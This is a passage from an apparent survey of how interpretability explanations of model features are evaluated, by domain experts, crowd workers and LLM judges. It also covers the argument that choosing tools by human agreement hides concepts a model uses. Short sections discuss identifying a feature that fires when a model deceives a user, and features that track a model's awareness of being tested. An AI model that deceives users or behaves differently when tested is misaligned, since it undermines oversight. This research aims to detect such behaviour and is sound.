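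The same team had found a similar pattern among three populations in the Guatemalan rainforest, who classified plants and animals in similar ways but disagreed about how they relate to each other. One group thought that plants and animals help each other, and the other two denied it. Those two groups had immigrated to the area, so experience could explain part of the difference. This is why the researchers matched the anglers so closely. Atran, Medin and Ross, in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, add that people in a single culture can use several special-purpose classifications, depending on their interests.

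Putnam's argument about elms still holds, because a landscaper and a taxonomist can agree about which trees are elms even if they group trees differently. Deferring to experts works well when a feature matches a kind they have already named, but when it matches a grouping, a researcher has to choose whose grouping to use.

### Experts' criteria as a benchmark

Two related benchmarks try to record what experts consider important so that a program can apply it. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, score groups of pixels, words or measurements that an explanation method has picked out of an input. These groups are parts of the input, not directions inside the model. The score is

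$$\text{FIX} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{g \in G_i} A(g)$$

where $d$ is the number of parts in the input, $G_i$ is the set of groups that contain part $i$, and $A(g)$ is how well group $g$ matches expert knowledge, from 0 to 1. A part that belongs to no group counts as 0. If a method puts a quarter of an image's pixels into one group with a match of 0.8 and ignores the rest, it scores 0.2.

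For four of the six datasets, experts supply $A$ as a formula. For maps of matter in the universe, for example, the formula rewards groups that contain only dense clusters or only empty regions, because cosmologists reason about those structures. For the other two, gallbladder surgery and chest X-rays, experts mark the important regions, and $A$ is the overlap score from Network Dissection for the best-matching region. Jin and colleagues found that popular explanation methods scored poorly.

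*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. It covers seven tasks across three fields and draws on ten experts, five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology. Each task has a list of criteria. One criterion is that being over 65 makes a patient more susceptible to rapid sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

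A language model splits an explanation into separate claims and rejects any that have no basis in the input or are irrelevant to the answer. It then matches the remaining claims with the criteria and grades each match as complete (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). Each claim keeps its highest grade, and the explanation's score is the average across all claims. Suppose an explanation of a high sepsis risk makes four claims. The claims about temperature and heart rate together meet one criterion in full, so each gets 1. A vague claim about age partly meets another criterion and gets 0.5, and a claim about the patient's distress gets 0 because it has no basis in the record. The score is 2.5 / 4, or 0.625.

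OpenAI's o3 model reviewed the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task. The experts then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and refined others. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

That figure is good evidence that experts found few criteria in the drafts plainly wrong, but weaker evidence that the lists describe how experts think. It measures how much of the draft survived, not how much was missing, and omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. A draft can also anchor the people who edit it. If o3 had drafted a list of fish categories from biology textbooks, a Menominee angler might have found every entry correct without thinking to add "river fish". Asking a second set of experts to write their own lists before seeing the draft would show how much their lists overlap with it.

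Later interviews suggest that experts who accept a criterion do not necessarily reason with it. The sepsis experts emphasised that diagnosis in practice is more flexible than scoring rules, and the cardiac experts objected to some category definitions, including one that treated 30 as an advanced age. In Havaldar and colleagues' instructions for adding a new field, expert review of the drafted criteria is optional.

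The experts also discussed 10 to 20 scored examples per task and largely agreed with the grades. However, six of the paper's authors, all machine learning doctoral students trained by the experts, did the numerical check, using 35 examples. They judged 92% of the grades accurate but agreed with one another only moderately on this step (kappa = 0.405).

The criteria are separate from the rest of the system, so a user can swap in a different expert's list without changing anything else. This would help with disagreements like the one between the anglers, because a researcher could score the same explanation once by Menominee criteria and once by majority-culture criteria and report both results. Havaldar and colleagues did not need to do this because their experts reached consensus, so it is unknown how much the scores would change with different experts.

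They tested whether models that answer correctly also explain their answers as experts would. For most tasks and prompts, they found no significant correlation between accuracy and the expert score. With 100 examples per task, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so they could have missed a weak one.

| Task | Model | Expert score | Correct answers |
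|---|---|---|---|
| Type of astronomical object | GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 19.1% |
| Cardiac arrest | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.675 | 45.4% |
| Cardiac arrest | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.529 | 67.7% |
| Sepsis | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.562 | 58.8% |
| Sepsis | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.355 | 64.7% |

On both medical tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than the other model in the table but had a lower expert score. On the astronomy task, GPT-5-mini's explanations closely matched the experts' criteria, but about four in five of its answers were wrong. A model can evidently describe the right kind of evidence but fail to draw the right conclusion from it.

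### Five clinicians and thirty features

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, asked experts to score descriptions of a model's internal features, something FIX and T-FIX don't do. They trained SAEs on the activations of a system that matches medical questions with passages from the literature. A small medical language model wrote a description of each feature from ten texts that activated it strongly and two that didn't activate it.

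Five medical experts then read a feature's description and a passage, and rated how likely the feature was to fire on the passage, from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes). There were 30 features and 30 passages, half of which activated the feature in question. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.81 with the correct answers. The AUC was 0.92, so an activating passage would get a higher rating than a non-activating one about 92% of the time. The averages classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and the three errors were all activating passages classified as non-activating.

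The 30 features were a random sample from the 60 with the highest automatic interpretability scores. Bouchacourt and Brison scored 2,379 features for the SAE they analyse in most detail, so a top 60 would be about 2.5% of them. Across the scored features, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the correct answers. The experts' 0.81 therefore applies only to top-scoring features, and it doesn't show that experts predict better than the language model, because the two figures come from different sets of features.

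The selection also tends to exclude the features for which expertise would matter most. To reach the top 60, a feature needed a description that a small language model could both write and apply. If a feature captured a subtle pattern that a cardiologist would have recognised but the model described badly, it had little chance of reaching the experts.

The model was instructed to write the descriptions in plain language with no abbreviations, for example "heart attack" instead of "MI". Features in the SAE have labels such as "bone", "kidney stones" and "quality of life", which most adults could apply about as well as a doctor. Bouchacourt and Brison didn't include lay raters, so the study can't show whether medical training made a difference. A more informative design would draw features from the whole range of scores, have a clinician and a non-specialist each describe every feature, and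 ask both kinds of rater to use both descriptions. The researchers call the evaluation small-scale. With 27 correct out of 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%.

### Who is the expert on deception?

It is much less clear whom to ask about a feature that fires when a model is deceiving a user. Psychologists study lying, lawyers deal with fraud, and interpretability researchers know how the feature was found.

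Putnam's argument gives none of these experts authority over the word, because "deception" may be more like "chair" than like "elm". Most people don't wait for a specialist to tell them whether a true but misleading answer is deceptive. Experts may be better at finding out what happened in a particular case, but deciding what counts as deception is a different skill. Professions might also define the word to suit their purposes, as landscapers do with trees. A lawyer might care whether someone relied on a false statement, and a psychologist whether the speaker intended to mislead.

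T-FIX gives some idea of what to expect for deception, since politeness and emotion also depend on social context. The psychology experts mostly agreed with the automatic grades when the cue was explicit, such as "thank you" or an emoji, but disagreed more when it was indirect. For example, the automatic grader gave full marks to a claim that the word "we" conveyed solidarity, while the experts gave it only partial credit because "we" referred to an institution. Much of the deception that matters for safety is likely to be indirect.

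Researchers who study a model's awareness of being tested have an advantage over outside experts, because they wrote the tests and so know which inputs are tests. But a feature that fires on every test and on no real conversation might represent the idea of a test, or it might respond to tidy formatting or implausible scenarios that the tests share. The researchers can say with authority that the feature separates their tests from the other inputs, but not that the model represents the tests as tests.

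The limited evidence suggests that interpretability researchers make careful raters. In Oikarinen and colleagues' validation experiment, three members of the team rated images for the ten neurons, and their agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.774, compared with 0.395 for crowd workers. The team had chosen concepts with little ambiguity, so the higher agreement mostly reflects attention and shared habits. On less clear-cut judgements, the two SAE researchers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on only 70% of relation labels, and Borowski and colleagues found that experience with neural networks didn't help people predict what a unit responds to. Researchers may well be the right people to design tests for a deception feature, but they would need to state which definition of deception they used and ideally score the feature under more than one.

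### Right answers by other routes

Even if the right experts agreed perfectly, their agreement would not show that an explanation is faithful. Experts know about elms, sepsis and fraud, but a feature's explanation is a claim about a model, which may not work the way an expert does.

Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, warns that medical image models tend to learn shortcuts, which can fail when X-rays come from a different hospital or machine. Suppose a network recognises pneumonia partly from marks left by the scanner in a ward with many pneumonia patients. The faithful description of the feature is "images from that scanner". Radiologists would find no clinical sense in it, and their criteria would give it no credit. The description "cloudy areas in the lower lung" would score well but hide the network's reliance on the scanner, which is the fault the hospital most needs to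 know about.

Carloni also studied a network that classifies breast masses by comparing parts of an image with learned examples, and asked a radiologist how good the examples were, whether they were clinically valid and whether the overall explanations were relevant. The network's design ensures that it uses these comparisons, so the radiologist could concentrate on whether they made medical sense. Most networks have no such guarantee, and a radiologist's approval of an explanation can't show that the network uses what the explanation describes.

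T-FIX has the same limit. It checks whether a claim has a basis in the patient's data and bears on the prediction, but it has no access to what the model computed. Havaldar and colleagues describe two models that both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One mentions that the patient is 37 and gets a low score, while the other mentions a high temperature and heart rate and gets a high score. If both models had relied on age, the low-scoring explanation would be the more faithful one.

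One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows that an explanation can be useful because it departs from expert reasoning. The question was which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and a passage containing the answer twenty-third. Features for "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the acne passage, which repeated those words, and only the "infant health" feature favoured the passage with the answer. A clinician would start from the fact that the patients are newborns. An explanation written to satisfy clinicians would put that fact first and misdescribe how the system made its mistake.

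A model can also reason well in a way that no expert does. If a model is reliably right about sepsis but clinicians keep rating its explanations badly, it may have found a shortcut that will fail at other hospitals, or a real warning sign that clinicians haven't noticed. The expert score would be low in both cases, so to tell which it is, researchers have to test the model on patients from other hospitals and change the suspected feature to see whether its predictions change. If the sign is real, they could try teaching it to the clinicians.

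## Language models as substitutes for human raters

Clinicians, anglers and crowd workers can rate a few dozen features, but an SAE often has tens of thousands. Researchers therefore usually rate features with a language model, which they call an LLM judge.

### From passages to a score

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, used a typical procedure to test a new way of training SAEs. A first model, the explainer, reads 15 passages in which a feature is active, with the activating words marked. It has to sum up the pattern in one sentence of at most 30 words, neither too specific nor too broad. In one example, the marked words include "round" in a passage about a bowl and "circular" in one about craters on the Moon, and the explanation is that the feature fires on words describing round or circular shapes.

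A second model, the judge, reads the explanation and 15 new passages, and lists those where it predicts the feature will fire. Five clearly fit the explanation, such as one about a circular silver bezel, and nine clearly don't. The remaining one mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series. The judge has to decide whether that counts, just as a human rater has to decide whether a goose running along the water is in flight. The feature's score is the share of the 15 predictions that are correct.

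This method, called detection, is one of three in common use. The other two work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whole passages | Does the feature fire anywhere in this passage? |
| Fuzzing | Passages with some tokens marked | Do the marked tokens fit the explanation? |
| Simulation | Passages, token by token | How strongly does the feature fire on each token? |

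Fuzzing can expose an explanation that gets the topic of a passage right but the words wrong. Simulation, which OpenAI used on GPT-2, scores an explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In each of these methods, a language model judge takes the place of a person reading the explanation, and a program checks the judge's answers against the feature's activations.

Other researchers ask the model for an opinion instead of a prediction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o read the passages that activate a feature, explain the feature and rate its interpretability from 1 to 5. Because GPT-4o does not have to predict activations, nothing shows when its rating is too generous. The method therefore measures acceptance and has the same weaknesses as measures of acceptance in human studies.

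### Three annotators and thirty features

Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as their judge and checked it against three people with high-school-level English, whom they recruited at a university. For each of 30 features, each person wrote their own explanation and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3% of a person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5-mini's, but the scores based on people's predictions had a correlation of only 0.74 with those based on the model's.

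Both figures can be right because the match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation compares scores. A match rate of 97.3% leaves 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. In each disagreement, only the person or the judge is right, which moves their scores for that feature apart by one fifteenth. That is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but average scores in the study were mostly around 0.92, so the differences between features may be hardly any bigger. A few disagreements can therefore weaken the correlation, as an invented example with 30 features shows.

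| Judge's correct predictions (out of 15) | Features | Person gets one more right | Person gets one fewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 14 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The person and the judge disagree once on each of 12 features, so they match on 438 of 450 predictions, or 97.3%. The correlation between their scores is 0.74.

The 97.3% match is far above chance. If five of the 15 passages activate each feature, two raters guessing at that rate would agree 56% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.94. A bigger concern is that most of the passages are easy to judge. Any reader can see that a sentence about Facebook doesn't describe a round shape. If the person and the judge always disagreed about one borderline passage per feature, like the "eleventh round", and agreed about the rest, they would still match 93% of the time.

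Neither figure shows that the explanations are faithful, because a person and a judge who make the same wrong prediction count as a match. The figures also don't show whether GPT-5-mini differs from people more than people differ from each other, because Jin and colleagues did not report how closely the three annotators agreed with each other. The annotators' individual correlations with the model ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87.

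Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, a larger model from the same developer. Both judges ranked five types of SAE in the same order, with the new type first and a standard type called Batch TopK second. But when the researchers trained each of the leading types five times, these two both averaged 0.931, so the difference both judges found probably came from a single round of training.

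Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 100 features. The people and the model put nearly the same percentage of features into each of three categories, and most of their interpretability ratings were less than two points apart. Matching percentages are weak evidence of agreement, because two raters could each call half the features "low-level" without choosing any of the same ones. The new SAE scored above 4.4 and the strongest established one scored between about 3.7 and 4.0, so a one-point gap between raters is larger than the difference between the SAEs. Averaging over 100 features would cancel out random errors of that size, but not a general tendency to rate too high.

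### Scoring well without reading the explanation

Even a careful judge can produce a misleading score if the test contains clues to its answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in the data on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features, explanations and judges' answers.

A typical fuzzing test there has 20 passages that activate a feature and five that don't. In the activating passages, a program marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In each of the others, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, including those below the 30% threshold. The non-activating passages therefore have more marks. For GPT-2 features, they average 3.6, compared with 1.9 in the activating passages.

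Someone who knows how many marks the non-activating passages carry can reject every passage with that number and accept the rest, without reading the explanation. Chen tried this rule on 1,001 stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected, was 0.969. The LLM judges, which had the explanations, scored 0.838, and guessing would score 0.5.

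The rule has an advantage in this comparison because nobody told the judges how many marks to look for. Chen therefore also tested a second rule, which uses only the marks visible in a test and rejects the passages with the most marks. On 500 new features, with the analysis fixed in advance, the second rule scored 0.902 and the judges scored 0.844. On only 27 tests from Gemma, a newer model, it had no clear lead over the judges.

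Simulation data can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's passages are usually 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones peak at the ninth token because the program crops the text around the highest activation. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for all the others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

These results don't show that the judges use the giveaways. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the two judges, changed by only 0.001. The evidence on the other judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is less clear. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those passages may be harder.

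A more direct test is to replace each explanation with one written for a different feature. Chen did this with two models on new passages, cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. Both models were clearly using the explanations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses from set answers instead of writing text, had a simulation score of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019.

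A fuzzing score of 0.838 is therefore hard to interpret on its own, just as CLIP-Dissect's ratings would be without the ratings for random descriptions. Chen recommends reporting, alongside every judge's score, the best score that a rule can get without the explanation. Comparisons between SAEs may still be sound, since the same flaw usually affects the scores of both. In the one published comparison that Chen could rescore, removing the giveaway changed a gap of 0.03 by 0.004.

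### Scoring the same features again

Asking human raters the same question twice helps to separate careless errors from lasting differences. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did something similar with automated scores. They scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

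$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is how much features differ from each other and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is how much a single feature's score varies from one run to the next. Researchers usually call values above 0.75 good and values below 0.5 poor. The estimate can be slightly negative when there is no stable difference between features. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and the second is for the larger Apertus-8B.

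| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to simulation and detection scores, so those scores seem to depend on the explanation's meaning. Fuzzing scores changed a great deal, even though the rewording was meant to preserve the meaning. Simulation scores were most sensitive to the random draw, and detection scores were most sensitive to the collection of text, which accounted for half of their variance on Apertus. But with both simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another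 about as much as they would by chance.

On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in how the features behave, because a feature that responds to computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But individual scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, where specialised features are a less likely explanation.

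van der Ben and colleagues conclude that choices about the procedure account for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7%. This doesn't necessarily make comparisons between SAEs worthless. If the three types they tested are about equally interpretable, the type would account for little variance even with a perfect test. Averages over a couple of hundred features can also be fairly dependable when individual scores aren't.

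The result is more damaging for anyone who uses scores to choose individual features for closer study, because a different draw might have produced a different list. The researchers suggest repeating the test on several draws and reporting the reliability. They used Gemini Flash as the judge throughout, so their figures don't include variation between judges.

### Where models have the advantage

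Repeating a test is much easier with a language model than with people. In one of Chen's comparisons, Jev answered about 280,000 questions, in batches of about 64 that took a median of 1.15 seconds each. Jin and colleagues' three annotators made 1,350 predictions in total. Van der Ben and colleagues still consider automated scoring the most scalable way to interpret individual features, but want researchers to use it more carefully. Using a model also makes it practical to run the controls that studies often lack, such as shuffled explanations.

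Models can be more consistent too. The reliability of 0.93 for reworded explanations on Apertus compares well with the crowd workers' record in Oikarinen and colleagues' study. The drawback of this consistency is that a model that misreads a word in one passage will probably misread it in the next, whereas thirty people's careless mistakes tend to cancel out.

A language model's wide knowledge may be its most important advantage as a rater. When crowd workers can't tell elms from other trees, the label "elm" scores no better than "tree". A model that has learned from botany texts could apply the more exact label to written passages, and could do the same for drug names or Arabic prefixes. Jin and colleagues' human check couldn't reveal this advantage, because for a feature that fires on rare drugs, the model's knowledge would show up mainly as disagreement with annotators who had never heard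 of them.

An LLM judge may know terms that the person using an explanation does not. If an explanation says "retinoids" and the judge predicts the feature well from it, the explanation works for a reader who knows what retinoids are, but it may be useless to the person who has to act on it. High scores from LLM judges are therefore better evidence that an explanation is informative than that people will understand it.

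### Agreement between models as a stand-in for truth

One model's explanation might be wrong, so a natural remedy is to ask several models. DECODE, which Kim and colleagues built to find bad features and explanations, uses Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as explainers. The idea comes from qualitative research, in which several people code the same interviews and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

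DECODE splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With $N$ explainers, the consensus score for a feature is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1}\, W_k$$

where $E_k$ is the number of explainers with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in it. Each explainer has a weight of 1 to divide among its phrases, so long explanations don't count for more. Suppose a feature fires on "plume", "quill" and the "down" in "down pillow". If all three explainers write "words about birds", the consensus score is 1. If one of them writes "words about feathers" instead, and DECODE treats that as a different meaning, the score drops to a third, even though one of the explanations is now better.

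Models trained on similar text can easily make the same mistake, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that consensus may reflect shared biases. They therefore also show users detection and fuzzing scores and a third score based on similarity of meaning. Llama is the judge for detection and fuzzing and also one of the explainers.

In a case study, three interpretability researchers used DECODE to sort 16,384 features into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation" (the passages that activate the feature have no coherent pattern). Each researcher assigned a final category by hand to between 85 and 106 features, less than 1% of the total. A program then learned from these labels and sorted the rest.

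All three sessions put roughly half of the features in "well-explained" and most of the others in "noisy activation". They differed much more on the rarer categories. One researcher's session put 70 features in "missed syntax", where the explanations overlook a pattern in spelling or word form, and another's put 1,187 there. Those totals were based on three and six hand labels, respectively.

To measure accuracy, an LLM and one of the paper's authors relabelled 233 of the features, and the author chose the final labels after reading the LLM's reasons. The accuracy measure, macro-F1, weights each category equally and is 1 when every label is correct.

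| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, including the program's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's hand labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The program's labels | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' combined labels are no better than one expert's hand labels. They are much better than the labels from a single session, but nearly all of that gain came from replacing the program's labels with human ones. The extra hand labels made a net difference of 158 labels, compared with only nine from majority voting between experts. The 233 features were harder than average, because DECODE directs users to ambiguous cases.

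Automated scoring classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and only 10% as noisy, while the experts identified between 67% and 87% of them as noisy, depending on the session. A language model can apparently find a high-scoring description for a set of passages in which people see no pattern. The people might have missed a pattern, but the answer key can't show whether they did, because it also comes from a person's judgement, made with a model's help.

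DECODE's consensus also influenced one of the experts, who read the models' shared phrases before looking at the passages. For one feature, the shared phrase was "missing". The expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as inadequate, but later noticed that passages with wording such as "citation omitted" expressed the same thing. The expert reversed this judgement and two others. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first suggestion one hears. The two experts who formed their own ideas first didn't have this problem.

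Three reversals by one expert are weak evidence, and the expert may have been right to switch to the models' answer each time. Even so, a person who has already seen the models' answer can't check it independently. Kim and colleagues recommend showing people the passages before the consensus.

### Whose boundaries a judge uses

Suppose a feature in a multilingual model fires on the Russian word *goluboy*, light blue, but not on *siniy*, dark blue. An explainer describes it in English as "the colour blue". A judge that can distinguish the two Russian words will still accept passages containing either, because its task is to apply the English description. If the other test passages are random text, hardly any will mention *siniy*, so the explanation will get a nearly perfect score. The judge's ability to distinguish the words doesn't help unless the explanation makes the same distinction or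 the test includes passages about dark blue.

*Jury Duty*, which compared American and Chinese annotators' answers to the same questions about images, also tested six models as judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese developers. They rated 626 computer-generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half showing American versions and half Chinese. Annotators within each group agreed fairly well, but the correlation between the two groups' ratings was −0.12. An American and a Chinese annotator might disagree, for example, about whether convenience-store food looks appetising.

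On American images, the models' ratings were closer to the American annotators', with an average error of 0.87 points, compared with 1.10 for the Chinese annotators. On Chinese images, they were much closer to the Chinese annotators', with an average error of 0.94 points, compared with 1.83 for the American annotators. The country where a model was developed made only a small difference, and even American models' ratings of Chinese images were closer to the Chinese annotators'.

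The models leaned toward the Chinese annotators partly because they rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2, so they tended to match whichever group rated more generously. For the disputed images in this collection, that was usually the Chinese group, and a different collection might have made the same models seem closer to the American annotators. Generous ratings don't fully explain the lean, though. Telling the models to answer as an American moved their ratings toward the American annotators' ratings, but on Chinese images five of the six models still stayed closer to the Chinese annotators. Showing them examples of one group's ratings didn't correct the lean either.

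These were questions of taste and appropriateness, and both groups agreed about which culture each image showed. The results therefore apply most directly to methods like Shi and colleagues', in which a model rates interpretability on a five-point scale. A judge that avoids low ratings would make every SAE look good. The cultural lean may be smaller in detection, where the judge decides whether a passage fits a description, because that task is closer to recognition.

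To test judges' concept boundaries directly, researchers would need cases on which groups of people are known to differ, such as darts and hiking in Verheyen and Storms's study. They could give a judge the same items, in several languages and with reworded questions, and see which group its answers matched. Telling a judge to answer as a Russian speaker or a botanist would be easier, but given the results in *Jury Duty*, researchers would need at least some answers from real Russian speakers or botanists before relying on that.

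## The argument that rewarding legibility hides what models use

Even if raters from every culture and profession agreed about an explanation, and every LLM judge agreed with them, their scores could still leave something out. A model may use distinctions that none of the raters has a concept for. If researchers then choose their tools by how well raters score the results, they may be choosing tools that miss those distinctions. The argument has four premises:

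1. Models use some distinctions that raters have no concept for.
2. Researchers choose methods and settings by human-agreement scores.
3. Choosing in this way makes researchers less likely to find those distinctions.
4. Some of those distinctions matter for safety.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a version of the whole argument in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Most other work bears on only one of the four premises, and some premises are better supported than others.

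### Concepts that raters lack

A model-native concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, whether or not people have a concept for it. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that a person who lacks one of a model's concepts might still learn it, given effort or a good explanation. They reserve the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model uses in its computation but that people could not understand even with help.

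Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a general form of this claim the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time and good tools. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, and ask other researchers to prove or refute them. They do argue that interpretability research depends on something like the weak version, because researchers could hardly proceed if they couldn't understand most of a model's concepts. This dependence gives researchers good reason to hope the conjecture is true, but it isn't evidence for it.

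The first premise needs only distinctions that the raters in a study lack, and these need not be alien to people in general. Many crowd workers, for example, don't know elms well enough to recognise one. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, provide a clearer case from inside language models. Most SAE features are inactive on most text, but some are active very often, and researchers suspected that these were a by-product of SAE training. Sun and Stolfo removed the part of the model's activations that these features describe and trained new SAEs on the rest. This suppressed new features of the same kind, which suggests that the originals reflected something in the model.

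Sun and Stolfo then worked out what several groups of these features do. Some track position in the text, for example, and others regulate how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next words. A crowd worker who read passages that activate such a feature would probably see nothing in common among them. The concept is unfamiliar to most people, but the researchers could still describe it in a few words of technical English.

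Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that fires on a deceptive promise in a conversation, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step in a computer program that changes its result. A person might call the feature "broken expectations", but the model might be grouping the cases by a more exact relation that people have no concept for. This example and the others in the paper are hypothetical.

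### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, which starts from all the states that one part of a model could be in. They count any set of these states as a property, because it draws a line between the states inside the set and those outside. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A description is a finite string of symbols, in words, mathematics or computer code.
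2. One could in principle list all such strings in order, so there are at most as many descriptions as whole numbers.
3. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, the model has infinitely many possible states.
4. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members. An infinite set therefore has too many subsets to list.
5. So some properties of the model's states have no description.

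If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$ the set of all its subsets, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of properties that have a description, then

$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of states, $N$, and $2^N$ properties. Each property can be described, if only by listing the states it includes, but most of these descriptions are far too long to use. For example, ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 states and about $10^{308}$ properties. There are only about $10^{143}$ strings of 100 letters and spaces, so nearly all of those properties have no description of that length.

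The mathematics is correct, but it also applies to much simpler systems than language models. If temperature is continuous, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees can be in infinitely many states, and nearly all sets of those states are indescribable. The thermostat uses only one of these sets, the temperatures below 19 degrees, which is easy to understand. Pierucci and colleagues accept this limit. They say most of the properties they count are arbitrary, and that whether trained models use any beyond human concepts is an empirical question.

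The argument also counts a property as describable if a computer program can specify it, even if people have no concept for it. A trained network is itself a finite program, and a few thousand stored numbers are enough to specify an SAE feature. Every feature that a real network computes is therefore describable in this sense, so the indescribable properties in the infinite version are ones that no real network computes. The finite version is more relevant, because a feature could well have an exact description in numbers and no short one in English. How often that happens depends on what training produces, which we can't determine by counting.

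### Human text and shared representations

One reason to expect language models to use mostly familiar concepts is that they learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people's categories shape that text. Pierucci and colleagues agree that this should create a large overlap between a model's distinctions and human ones.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) replies that learning from human text does not guarantee familiar concepts, and cites AlphaZero, which developed ideas about chess and Go that were new to experts. AlphaZero is weak evidence about language models because it learned by playing against itself rather than from human games. A better reason for doubt is that training a model to predict text also rewards it for tracking regularities that writers never noticed, such as how often rare words follow certain sentence structures.

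Research on language offers some support for overlap between human concepts and those models use. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues against treating language models as irreducibly alien and points to a growing body of work finding parallels between the structures linguists propose and those that emerge in neural networks. Pierucci and colleagues would reply that researchers found these parallels by looking for them. To train a probe, a small program that reads one property from a model's activations, a researcher needs examples that people have labelled with that property. Methods like this are good at finding human concepts in a model but can't show what share of the model's concepts are human ones.

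*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and proposes inventing new words for the machines' concepts. In its demonstrations, one new word controls how long a model's answers are, and another makes the answers more varied. Both words are useful, but people could already name length and variety, so the experiments don't test the premise.

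Other evidence comes from comparing models with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as models become more capable they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if some learned from images and others from text. If that were true, it would be natural to hope that human concepts are close to that representation too.

One test uses captioned photographs. For each photograph, researchers find the ten others that an image model represents as most similar. They do the same for its caption with a language model, then count how many of the ten match. With 1,000 pairs, unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, called global, compare all the similarities at once.

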